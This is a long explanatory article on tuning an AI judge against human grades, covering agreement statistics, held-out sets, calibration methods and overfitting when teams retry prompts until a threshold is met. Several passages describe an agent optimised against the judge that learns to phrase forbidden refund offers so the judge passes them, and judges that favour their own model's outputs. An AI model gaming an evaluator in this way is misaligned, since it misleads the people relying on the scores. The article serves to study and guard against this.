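# Tuning an AI judge on human grades until an agent passes a threshold: overfitting, drift and Goodhart effects

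## How does a loop of human grading, recalibration and rerunning work?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as answering a customer, looking up an order and changing a booking. Most of its output is free text, so developers have no answer key to check it against, and most teams don't have time to read it all. Many teams therefore have a second language model, the judge, grade it. A judge is only useful if its grades resemble those that competent people would give, so teams grade a sample by hand, compare their grades with the judge's, and adjust the judge until the two mostly match. This is called calibrating or aligning the judge. The judge then grades in place of people while the team improves the agent.

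In a hypothetical example, a company collects 50 conversations from its customer-support agent. An experienced support lead marks each one pass or fail, based only on whether the agent solved the problem within company policy, and explains each grade in a sentence or two. She passes 40 and fails 10. The team then runs the judge on the same conversations without showing it her grades. The judge's prompt includes a short rubric with the criteria for a pass. Its verdicts match hers on 41 of the 50 conversations, or 82%. The team has agreed to stop tuning the judge when agreement reaches 90%, or 45 of 50.

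Someone then reads the nine mismatches. In six of them, the support lead failed a conversation that the judge passed, and in several of those the agent had promised a refund that company policy forbids. The rubric doesn't mention refunds, so the team adds a line about them and runs the judge on the 50 conversations again. The judge now matches the support lead on 45, so the team stops tuning it. From then on, only the judge grades conversations. The team rewrites the agent's instructions, runs the new agent on a batch of customer requests and measures the share of conversations that the judge passes. If the share is too low, the team revises the agent and runs it again.

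### Measuring the match

The 90% in this story is plain agreement, the share of items on which the judge and human grades match. This measure has a well-known weakness when one grade is much more common than the other. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* gives the standard example of a judge that passes everything and scores 90% because 90% of the test items deserve a pass.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two graders would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall pass rate:

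κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The support lead passes 80% of the conversations, and the revised judge passes 86%. If their grades were independent, both would pass a conversation 0.80 × 0.86 = 68.8% of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.716. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.65, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

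Two further measures separate the kinds of error. The judge is meant to detect failures, so "fail" is the positive class here. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of outputs the human failed that the judge also failed. The true negative rate is the share of outputs the human passed that the judge also passed. Some teams make "pass" the positive class, which swaps the two figures. Precision, which is usually reported with recall, is the share of outputs the judge failed that the human also failed.

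| | First judge | Revised judge | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fails it catches (of 10) | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Human passes it confirms (of 40) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Agreement | 82% | 90% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| True negative rate | 92.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

The revised judge meets the team's rule but still misses four of the ten bad conversations. A single summary figure such as kappa can hide this error, even though it is the one the team cares about most. The judge's kappa of 0.65 is above the 0.61 that Chrome for Developers wants two human experts to reach before a team trusts their grades.

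The 90% measures how well the judge fits its tuning set, the 50 conversations the team used to revise the judge and decide which version to keep. The team has no held-out set, which would consist of human-graded items that played no part in any revision or choice. The figure may well be lower on new conversations.

### Two loops

The procedure contains two loops. In one, the team adjusts the judge to agree with a fixed set of human grades. In the other, the team keeps the judge fixed and changes the agent to reach a high pass rate. This second loop can run without any human grading, because the judge's grades are the standard.

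Any error left in the judge when tuning stops therefore becomes part of the agent's target. In the example, a new version of the agent could score higher by producing more of the kind of conversation the judge wrongly passes, and this risk grows with the number of revisions.

In practice the loops interleave. Hamel Husain, a consultant who writes that he has helped over 30 companies set up their evaluations, describes such a cycle in hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*. An expert grades the agent's outputs, and the team fixes the agent's obvious faults before building a judge. The team then revises the judge's prompt until the judge and the expert agree, and uses the judge to score more interactions. It traces the failures to their causes, fixes the agent again and goes back to the expert. Unlike the bare version of the procedure, this brings a person back into the agent's loop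 at intervals.

Teams that interleave changes to the judge and the agent need to track them separately. If both change between two runs and the pass rate rises, either change could explain the rise. In *Align LLM Evals with Human Judgment*, the tool vendor Arize recommends keeping the graded dataset and the comparison method constant while tuning the judge, so that any change in agreement comes from the prompt. Comparing two agents likewise requires using the same frozen judge for both.

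### Three meanings of "confidence threshold"

Teams that say they tune "until the confidence threshold is passed" may mean any of three numbers.

The agreement threshold is the level of judge-human agreement at which recalibration stops, here 45 of 50. It applies to the judge's grades across a whole set of items.

Judge confidence is the judge's estimated probability that a particular verdict matches the human one. A team might send every conversation with a confidence below 0.9 to a person. The confidence is useful only if it is calibrated in the statistical sense. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) define this in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* to mean that, among all the items for which the judge gives some grade a probability p, people assign that grade in about a share p of cases. They consider this unlikely to hold for a model's raw probabilities. A judge can match people on 90%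 of items and still give a confidence of 0.99 to the verdicts it gets wrong.

The agent's pass rate is the share of its outputs that the judge passes, and a company may use it to decide whether to release the agent. In the example, the revised judge passes 43 of the 50 conversations (86%), while the support lead passed 40 (80%). If the company required a pass rate of at least 85%, it would release the agent based on the judge's grades but not on the support lead's, even though the judge had met its agreement threshold.

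### Ways to recalibrate a judge

The simplest method, used in the support example, is **editing the rubric by hand**. In Arize's example of a weather agent, the starting prompt's only criterion is whether a response is helpful. The revised prompt, written after reviewing the mismatches, adds that a response is unhelpful if it gives Celsius to a user who asked for Fahrenheit or returns raw data instead of sentences. Each such edit turns a human reaction into an explicit rule. Husain also usually adjusts prompts by hand, and he reported little success with the automatic tools he had tried.

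**Adding examples.** The team can also add human-graded cases to the prompt, together with the grader's reasons. Husain did this for the software company Honeycomb, whose product turned plain-English questions into database queries. His judge prompt contained background on the query language, some guidelines and worked examples, each with a question, the query, the expert's critique and a verdict of good or bad. He writes on hamel.dev that a new employee should be able to understand each critique. A more elaborate version chooses different examples to suit each item being graded. Examples do not always help much. Maia Polo and colleagues tested them as an alternative to their own statistical method, and they performed poorly compared with the other approaches.

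In automatic prompt search, a language model rewrites the judge's prompt and a program keeps the versions that score best. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023; published at a conference in May 2024) describes AutoCalibrate, an early system for judges built on GPT-4. GPT-4 reads a handful of texts with expert scores, perhaps eight, and drafts scoring criteria that would explain the scores. The program repeats this with many random handfuls, measures how well each draft reproduces the expert scores and keeps the best. It then shows GPT-4 the cases where a surviving draft produces scores very different from the experts' and asks for a better version. In one revision, GPT-4 added to a fluency rubric that a summary should have the right format and not be, for instance, a list of bullet points.

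Liu and colleagues tested the system on six datasets covering summaries, sentences generated from structured data, and factual errors. They measured Spearman correlation, which is 1 when judge and experts rank the texts identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Average correlation rose from 0.578 to 0.638 on one summary dataset, from 0.493 to 0.529 on the other, and from 0.643 to 0.703 for factual errors. The baseline was the same GPT-4 prompt without criteria, so the gains show that criteria inferred from human scores beat having none, but not whether they beat criteria that a careful person would write. On the second summary dataset, the system scored only slightly higher than G-Eval, another GPT-4 judge (0.529 to 0.514). The algorithm also selects the final criteria using the same expert scores it used to draft them, and it has no step with a held-out set.

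A newer and more general prompt searcher is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. Applied to the support judge, it would run like this:

1. The team splits its graded conversations into a feedback set and a selection set. The program scores the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. The program picks a prompt from its pool, at first the only one, and runs the judge with it on a small random batch from the feedback set.
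3. A language model receives the prompt, the judge's reasoning and verdicts, the scores and any written feedback, and it proposes a rewritten prompt.
4. The program runs the same batch with the new prompt. If the score has improved, the new prompt joins the pool and the program scores it on the whole selection set.
5. The cycle repeats until the budget of runs is used up. The program returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

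In step 2, GEPA uses a "Pareto" rule to choose which prompt to revise. It draws from the prompts that have the top score on at least one item, and favours those that score highest on many. A prompt that handles refund disputes unusually well can still be chosen despite a mediocre average. Always revising the current best prompt tends to get the search stuck. In a comparison on four tasks with a small open model, the Pareto rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, against 6.1 for always revising the current best prompt.

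GEPA is attractive for tuning judges because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, it can use graders' written explanations of their scores. A support lead who writes a reason for every grade provides this feedback. But Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on prompts for tasks such as answering questions, solving mathematics problems and following instructions. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score over six tasks rose from 53.0 to 65.2 on separate test items. None of the six involved fitting a judge to human grades, so the case for using GEPA on judges rests on analogy. GEPA uses the selection set to choose the winning prompt, so those items count as tuning data, and a team needs a third group of items to get a held-out score.

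**Choosing which items people grade.** The methods so far take the human grades as given, but *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization* (Zhen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts with none and collects them a few at a time. To find items on which the judge is unsteady, the program has it score each item at four settings of the model's randomness and again on five paraphrases, then adds the score variances from the two tests. It also clusters the items by content to avoid batches of near-duplicates. People grade the items that rank highest on a weighted mix of uncertainty and variety. The language model that serves as the judge then, with separate instructions for each task, compares the judge's scores with the human ones to note what the judge's prompt gets wrong, and uses these notes to rewrite the prompt before the next batch.

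Zhen and colleagues tested this on a public set of graded summaries and an in-house health-coaching dataset, using four different language models. Most of the improvement came within five rounds, by which time people had graded 16% of the training items. Random selection and a density-based rule needed grades on 32 to 50% of the items to reach similar accuracy. In some experiments, test error rose again in later rounds. Zhen and colleagues attributed this to overfitting and handled it by stopping early.

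The saving in human labour looks real, though the evidence comes from two datasets. But items picked because the judge is uncertain about them don't represent what the agent usually does, so agreement on them is a poor measure of agreement in ordinary use. A team that grades this way needs a second, randomly chosen set to measure agreement.

A team can fine-tune the judge on human-graded items, which changes the model's weights rather than its prompt. Husain prefers to spend that effort on the agent, but makes an exception for small specialised classifiers. Maia Polo and colleagues note that training is hard with few labels and may be impossible when the team can access the model only through a provider's interface. Fine-tuning is seldom the natural choice for 50 support conversations.

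**Mapping judge scores to human scores.** The last method leaves both prompt and model alone and corrects the judge's output afterwards. In the approach of Maia Polo and colleagues, called Bridge, the judge first supplies a probability for each possible grade. The team reads these from the model's own output probabilities, or asks for a verdict many times (50 in their experiments) and counts. A standard regression for ordered grades then learns how those probabilities relate to the human grades. For pass/fail grades, with q as the judge's probability of a pass, the simplest version comes down to

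P(human passes) = σ( logit(q)/β − α )

where logit(q) is ln(q/(1 − q)), σ is its inverse, and the human grades determine the two constants α and β. Suppose the support lead's grades gave β = 2 and α = 0.5. A judge's 0.95 would then become about 0.73. This is a correction for overconfidence, and the output is the per-verdict confidence that a team needs if it wants to send doubtful cases to a person.

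The fitting used 20 to 320 human labels. Across six judges and two public datasets, the corrected scores beat the raw ones on average in accuracy, calibration and how closely the predicted probabilities fit the human grades. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also beat the raw scores. Bridge matched the regression on one dataset and clearly beat it on the other.

The full version adds features of the text, such as length, and can expose systematic differences between the judges' grades and people's. In these data the judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did, contrary to the common view that language-model judges overrate length. The method depends on the regression fairly describing how the two sets of grades relate, which Maia Polo and colleagues name as its chief limitation. A mapping also cannot supply knowledge that the judge lacks. If the judge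 gives the same probability to a forbidden refund and a permitted one, the simple formula above will not separate them.

### Common practice and advised stopping levels

The loop is now common practice. Husain's guide, which Willison (2024) summarised on his link blog in late October 2024, recommends relying on one principal expert's judgment, using pass/fail grades instead of five-point scales, and starting with about 30 graded examples, then adding more until no new kinds of failure appear. At Honeycomb, three rounds of prompt revision brought the judge to over 90% agreement with the company's expert, but Husain sets no universal level at which to stop. He says raw agreement was an acceptable measure at Honeycomb because about half of the queries were bad, and that teams with imbalanced data should look at precision and recall separately.

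Husain's later procedure is stricter. His *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, on hamel.dev, lists a set of instructions for checking judges, and *Validate Evaluator*, on skills.sh, gives the steps. The team collects about 100 graded records for each kind of failure, with roughly equal numbers of passes and fails even if real failures are rare. It sets aside 10 to 20% as a source of examples for the prompt, revises the prompt against another 40 to 45% until both the true positive and the true negative rate exceed 90%, and runs the judge once on the rest, which is a proper held-out set. The team then uses the judge's measured error rates to correct its figures on live traffic. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, printed similar advice from Husain to partition the data so that the judge cannot simply memorise the answers.

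Tool vendors also publish versions of this loop. In Langfuse's version, a coding assistant runs the judge on a graded dataset, reports the mismatches and edits the judge's prompt if asked.

| Guide | Human-graded items | Level at which to stop | Held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|
| hamel.dev | About 30 to start | "Acceptable" agreement; over 90% in the worked case | Error rates on unseen data only |
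| skills.sh | About 100 per kind of failure | True positive and true negative rates above 90% | One run on 40–45% of the items |
| Langfuse | 35 in the example | True positive and true negative rates of 0.90 (advanced mode) | None |
| Arize | 20–50 | Match rate above 0.85 | None; grade more items if agreement drops |
| Chrome for Developers | 30–50 | Precision and recall targets that the team sets by the cost of each error | 15–20 fresh items |

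These pages are good evidence of what practitioners do and what vendors tell customers to do, but they give no evidence that the levels are right. None of them compares agents built with a judge tuned to 0.85 against agents built with one tuned to 0.95. None derives its number from the harm a wrong verdict would cause, although Chrome for Developers does tell teams to consider that harm before setting a target.

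The Langfuse example shows that the decision to ship a judge can depend on very few conversations. The judge had to decide whether a support conversation had been escalated to a human. It correctly identified 13 of 14 escalated conversations and all 21 of the others. In the one it missed, the customer turned down a transfer and said he would email the chief executive. The report recommended shipping the judge, with a note to resolve a conflict between two rules in the prompt. A second miss would have lowered the true positive rate to 12 of 14, or 0.857, and the judge would have failed to meet the 0.90 threshold.

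## What does clearing the threshold prove?

Even in the most favourable case, where a team freezes its judge and runs it once on a held-out set of conversations, clearing the threshold proves less than a reader might assume from the headline figure. Repeated attempts at the threshold weaken the result further.

### What 35 conversations can show

Langfuse's escalation judge caught 13 of 14 escalated conversations and cleared all 21 others, so its true positive rate in the sample is 0.93. The team needs to know a different quantity, which is the rate the judge would reach over all the conversations it will go on to grade. The Wilson interval is a standard way to compute the range of rates compatible with a sample. It contains every true rate p for which the observed share p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p:

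|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

The 95% confidence interval for 13 of 14 runs from about 0.69 to 0.99, and the interval for 21 of 21 runs from about 0.85 to 1. Over many samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. Both intervals include rates below Langfuse's 0.90 threshold, so the true rate could be below it in either case.

A judge that catches only 85% of escalations in the long run would still catch at least 13 of 14 in about 36% of samples. One that catches 80% would do so in about 20% of samples. A good judge can also fail by chance. One that catches 93% in the long run would miss two or more of the 14, and so fall below the 0.90 threshold, about a quarter of the time.

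For the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.90, the judge would have to catch 35 escalations out of 35, or 52 out of 53. If it kept missing one in 14, the team would need about 425 escalated conversations. Only escalated conversations count, so if 5% of traffic ends in escalation, a team sampling at random would have to grade about 8,500 conversations to find 425.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that the graded conversations are a random sample of those the judge will be used on. If someone wrote them as test scenarios, or picked them because the right answer was clear, the true uncertainty is larger, and there is no formula for how much larger.

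### Agreement depends on the mix of outputs

A judge that passes everything reaches 90% agreement when 90% of the outputs are good, even though its kappa is 0. The same effect flatters judges that do some work. If the human fails a share f of the outputs, then

agreement = f × (true positive rate) + (1 − f) × (true negative rate)

When f is small, almost all the weight falls on confirming good outputs, which is the easy part of the job. The support company's revised judge caught 60% of the human fails and confirmed 97.5% of the passes. Suppose those two rates stay fixed while the agent changes:

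| Outputs the human fails | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Precision | Agreement of a judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 96% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.65 | 86% | 80% |
| 5% | 96% | 0.56 | 56% | 95% |

The judge is equally good at telling the two kinds of output apart in every row. Agreement rises from 79% to 96% because the agent improves, but a team could easily credit the judge. The judge's alarms also become less reliable, and nearly half of them are false in the last row. Kappa does not rise in the same way, but it also depends on the mix of outputs, so a kappa from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

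The same inflation affects agreement among people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports both kinds of measure for several public datasets. In one dataset, trained graders answered yes/no questions about how climate articles framed their subject. Pairs of graders matched on 79% of the answers, but Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was only 0.57.

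### The human ceiling

A 90% threshold also makes sense only if 90% is achievable. If two competent people agree on 70% of items, it is unreasonable to expect a judge to agree with either of them on 90%.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, put numbers on this for professional work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal memo or a sales forecast. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by professionals, and took over an hour on average for each comparison. OpenAI also built an experimental automated grader on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. Each verdict is 1 if the model's work wins, 0 if the professional's wins, and 0.5 for a tie. With H for a human verdict and A for the automated one, the two measures of agreement are

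human–grader agreement = E[ 1 − |H − A| ]

human–human agreement = E[ 1 − |H₁ − H₂| ]

where E is the average over the available verdicts on a piece of work, which the researchers then average over all the work. Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a preference as one half. Human–grader agreement came to 65.7% and human–human agreement to 70.8%.

The five-point gap looks small partly because the scale has a high floor. A grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%, since a tie is never more than half a point from any verdict. The automated grader's score is about three-quarters as far above that floor as a second expert's, and both scores are well below 90%.

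The automated grader also agreed less well with experts on the output of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. The averages exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not grade or was unlikely to grade reliably. OpenAI still recommends expert graders over the automated one.

Human–human agreement is not a strict upper limit, however. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than people do can match a person more often than a second person does. Suppose there are no ties and each expert independently gives the right verdict with probability q. Two experts then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.708 when q is about 0.82. A judge that was always right would match each expert about 82% of the time. The 70.8% is best read as the score to expect from one more expert. How far a judge could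 rise above it depends on why the experts disagree.

### Standing in for a human grader

The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues turns this comparison into a yes-or-no decision. The judge passes if it matches a group of people about as well as the group's own members do. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 randomly sampled items. With pass/fail grades it goes as follows:

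1. Set one grader aside. On each item, compute the share of the remaining graders that the judge matches, and the share that the absent grader matches.
2. Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the absent grader. Let ρ_human be the share on which the absent grader does at least as well as the judge. Items where they do equally well count towards both.
3. Test statistically whether ρ_judge > ρ_human − ε. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for trained graders and 0.1 for crowd workers.
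4. Repeat with each grader set aside in turn, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and their results show that a fixed agreement level means little by itself. When asked to choose which of 16 relations held between two words, GPT-4o matched the majority answer on only 38% of the items. It still narrowly passed, because pairs of human graders matched each other on only 33%. On a set of chatbot conversations graded by experts, it matched the majority on 68% but failed, because it did not win against any of the three experts. Accepting any judge above 60% agreement would have reversed both decisions.

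The result depends heavily on ε, the allowance given to the judge. At 0.2, a judge can pass while doing somewhat worse than the experts it replaces, so a pass means the judge is good enough for its price. A judge may also fail because there are too few items, and the chatbot set had only 120.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people grade every item. The test draws three human grades for each item, swaps one at random for the judge's, and compares agreement in the all-human and mixed panels over many resamples of the data. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic like kappa that works with any number of graders and can handle ordered grades. The judge passes if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that the swap raises disagreement by less than a tenth.

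Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings with a standard step-by-step prompt. The count rose to 95 when each model used its best prompting method, but picking the best of several tries on the same items inflates that figure. The task mattered most, with every judge passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing on four of the datasets. One of those four had the highest human agreement, with an alpha of 0.90, but the best mixed panel there reached only 0.61.

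Omar and colleagues also tried the GEPA prompt search on the open-weight judges, which provides some of the direct evidence missing from GEPA's original experiments. The search did not help, as judges with GEPA prompts passed in 18.8% of pairings, compared with 19.8% for the same models with the step-by-step prompt.

In 49 of the 71 passes, the mixed panel agreed more than the all-human one, which supports the view that human–human agreement is a benchmark and not a limit. One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, which allowed a direct check of whether the judges that passed were accurate. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt at least as accurate as the human graders, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, the test only works if the human graders agree to some extent. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha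 fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2.

About 100 items were often enough, which a small team could manage. But the support company has only one support lead, and both tests need at least three grades per item. Calderon and colleagues propose a variant for comparing the judge with a single expert. Even a clear pass shows only that the judge can replace a member of this pool of graders. If the whole pool overlooks forbidden refunds, a judge that also overlooks them will do well on the test.

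### A guarantee for the verdicts the judge is sure of

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use a judge that compares two answers to the same query and declines to choose when its confidence is low. For the remaining items, they give a statistical guarantee of the judge's agreement with the human preference, taken by majority where several people gave one.

The method needs a good confidence score. The two obvious candidates were both much too high: the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, and the number it gives when asked how sure it is. The researchers instead use a technique called simulated annotators. They put a few past preferences from one real annotator, typically five, in the prompt as examples and record the judge's probabilities for the new pair. They repeat this with examples from other annotators and average the results. The confidence score is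 the averaged probability of the favoured answer, which is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

With GPT-4 as judge on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this method cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. In a control experiment that put random preferences in the examples, the gap still fell to 0.113, so most of the gain on that dataset seems to come from averaging over varied prompts. Real preferences made more difference on a set of summaries, where the gap was 0.039 with them and 0.079 with random ones.

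The team then chooses how much disagreement α it will tolerate and how large a risk δ it will accept that the calibration sample misleads it. Write f(x) for the judge's verdict on item x and c(x) for its confidence. The method finds a cut-off λ such that

P( f(x) = y_human | c(x) ≥ λ ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If both α and δ are 0.1, at least 90% of the verdicts above the cut-off match the human preference, and at most one calibration sample in ten yields a cut-off for which this is false.

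The search for λ uses a procedure called fixed-sequence testing:

1. Start with a very strict cut-off, such as 0.999.
2. Count the judge's disagreements with people among the calibration items at or above the cut-off. From the binomial distribution, compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
3. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the cut-off a little and test again.
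4. Stop at the first failure and keep the last cut-off that passed.

Trying many cut-offs normally requires a statistical correction, but the fixed order makes it unnecessary. The procedure can end with a bad cut-off only if it passes the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most δ.

The upper bound makes this much stricter than a plain count. With 100 items above the cut-off and a target of 90%, a plain count would allow ten disagreements, while the bound, with δ at 0.1, allows five. With 50 items, the bound allows only one, so the support judge's 45 matches out of 50 would fall well short even on fresh conversations.

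The full system arranges judges in a cascade. A cheap model goes first, a stronger one takes over when the cheap model's confidence is below its cut-off, and if the strongest is also unsure the system declines to judge. *Trust or Escalate* reports 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test items, with about 400 to 500 calibration items and δ at 0.1. The middle columns of this table give the share of splits in which agreement on the test items met the target:

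| Dataset | Target | GPT-4 judges everything | GPT-4, cut-off that just meets the target on the calibration items | Full method | Items the full method judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 0% | 47.5% | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 0% | 54.4% | 91.0% | 63.2% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 0% | 56.5% | 90.2% | 42.6% |

The column for a cut-off that just meets the target is closest to what most teams do, and it is the best direct evidence of what clearing a threshold proves. On new items from the same source, such a cut-off met the target about half the time. This is expected, because the disagreement rate in a sample is about as likely to fall below the true rate as above it.

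The system meets the guarantee by judging only some of the items. On the summaries, it judged 77.9% of items with a target of 80%, but only 28.9% with a target of 95%. The items it declines are also harder for people. On a sample from Chatbot Arena, extra annotators sided with the majority 81.5% of the time on declined items and 90.2% on judged ones. A pass rate computed from the judged items alone would therefore cover easier cases than the agent faces, and someone still has to grade the rest.

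The proof assumes that calibration items and new items are independent draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. Agreement met the target in over 90% of splits at all five target levels. However, coverage at the 90% target was 31.8%, compared with 48.1% without the shift. These results are encouraging, but nobody had revised those chatbots to score well with the judge.

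A team that tunes its judge and then its agent breaks the assumption twice. If it edited the rubric until the judge matched the human grades on a set of conversations, the judge will disagree with humans less often on that set than on new conversations, so a bound computed from that set is too low. If the team then changes the agent, the new outputs come from a different source. The new version might make its forbidden refund offers in wording that the judge passes with high confidence. In both cases the guarantee doesn't hold until the team collects fresh grades, and after a change to the agent, those grades must be of the new agent's outputs.

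Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, include such a check in their method. They use a small sample of trusted labels to test whether the old calibration of the judge's scores still holds for each new version of a system. In their experiment on 4,961 chatbot prompts and five systems, the check detected the one system they had made adversarial. Ordinary confidence intervals computed from the raw judge scores never contained the true value. Grading more outputs with a biased judge narrows these intervals but doesn't correct the bias.

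### Picking the best of several outputs

Some teams have the agent write several answers and keep the one with the highest judge score. A judge can agree well with people overall and still be nearly useless for this. Suppose half of the support company's requests are password resets, which the agent handles correctly 95% of the time, and half are billing disputes, which it handles correctly 15% of the time. A judge that passed every reset and failed every dispute, without reading the replies, would reach 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.8, but it could not distinguish a good reply to a dispute from a bad one.

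Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four candidate answers each. GPT-5, as the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference was a stored score for each answer from an earlier evaluation pipeline, which Landesberg took as given and which need not be a human grade. Across all answers, judge and reference scores had a correlation of 0.47, a level that many teams would accept. The study then computed how much of the available improvement the judge's choices captured:

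recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

where each term is an average reference score. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, and a random choice among four would manage 25%.

The overall correlation includes agreement about which prompts get high or low scores for all their answers. Such differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores, and the judge largely matched them, but they don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers tied. Adding some deliberately bad answers to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making the judge any better at separating similar answers.

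Recalibrating the scores afterwards does not fix this, because a mapping that preserves the order of the scores cannot change which answer ranks first. In a further test with five judges, such a mapping improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

In one test on 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2% when the judge compared two answers directly. In a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four candidates, recovery was lower than with separate scores. This was true of both judges tried, though one was tested on only 100 prompts and the other on only 40. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right measure for comparing whole systems across many prompts. But a team that uses its judge to choose among an agent's answers has to test how well it makes that choice.

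### Agent errors and grader errors

A team that compares whole agents still has to interpret the pass rate. If g is the share of outputs that deserve a pass, then

pass rate = g × (true negative rate) + (1 − g) × (1 − true positive rate)

A low pass rate can mean that the agent is poor or that the judge rejects good work. A rise can mean that the agent improved or only that its outputs became more likely to pass the judge. The pass rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and correcting it for judge error requires human grades.

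Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, show how large the effect can be even when every task has a single correct number. They ran LAMBDA, an agent that writes and executes data-analysis code, on 153 such tasks. A person then read every transcript and found that 72 answers were correct. Three automated graders assessed the same runs:

| Grader | Correct answers passed (of 72) | Agent's apparent pass rate |
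|---|---|---|
| Program that takes the last number in the output | 19 | 12% |
| Program that looks for the answer near words from the question | 62 | 41% |
| Language model that reads the whole output | 70 | 46% |
| Human reader | 72 | 47% |

None of the graders passed a wrong answer, so all the differences come from correct answers that a grader missed. In one case the agent printed the right probability, 0.61, and then displayed some rows of the dataset. The keyword program picked up a 2 from a rounding command in the agent's code and marked the task as failed.

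These results come from one agent and one human grader, who could see the automated grades during part of the review. There were no wrong passes among 70, but by a common rule of thumb the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

The same experiment shows how a change to the agent can raise its pass rate without improving its analysis. When LAMBDA's output contained no clear answer, the system reminded it to reply with a single number. The language-model grader passed 25 answers (16%) without the reminders and 70 (46%) with them. The reminders changed the agent's output, so grader error does not account for the whole difference. But repeating the original question in the reminder brought no further benefit, and Zheng and Hsu conclude that the agent mostly knew what to compute and had lost track of how to report it. A team watching only the pass rate could easily have mistaken this for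 a large gain in analytical skill.

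## How does tuning until the judge passes overfit it to the human grades?

A judge is overfit when it matches human grades better on the conversations used to tune it than it would on new ones of the same kind. Sampling error can make a judge look better or worse than it is, but overfitting makes it look better, because the team revises versions that score badly and keeps one that scores well. That high score may come from a better prompt or from luck with these conversations, and the team can't tell which from the score alone.

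### Trying versions until one passes

Suppose the support company's judge truly agrees with the support lead on 80% of all conversations, and the team keeps rewriting the prompt without making it any better or worse. Every version then has the same true agreement, but the number of matches X on the 50 graded conversations varies by chance. The probability that one version reaches the 90% threshold comes from the binomial distribution:

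P(X ≥ 45) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(50−k), summed over k = 45 to 50, ≈ 0.048

One version therefore passes 4.8% of the time. If the team tries m versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.048)^m

which is about 39% for 10 versions and 63% for 20.

A team can run into this in two ways. It may write a batch of prompts, run them all and keep the highest scorer. If 20 versions each have a true agreement rate of 80% with the support lead, the winner matches the lead on about 45 of the 50 conversations on average, or 90%. Or the team may revise one prompt at a time and stop at the first version that passes. The chance of a pass within 20 attempts is again 63%, but the team has no reason to stop there. If it continues, it passes after about 21 attempts on average, with a judge that scores about 91% on the graded conversations and 80% on new ones.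 This stopping rule favors lucky scores because the team tries again after an unlucky low score but doesn't repeat the test after a lucky high one.

Real versions are not independent, because two prompts that differ by one line give the same verdict on most conversations. Twenty attempts are therefore less likely to produce a pass than 20 independent ones would be. The table shows roughly how the probability of a pass falls as the correlation between versions' scores rises, using a normal approximation and holding the true agreement at 80%.

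| Versions tried | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 39% | 24% | 11% |
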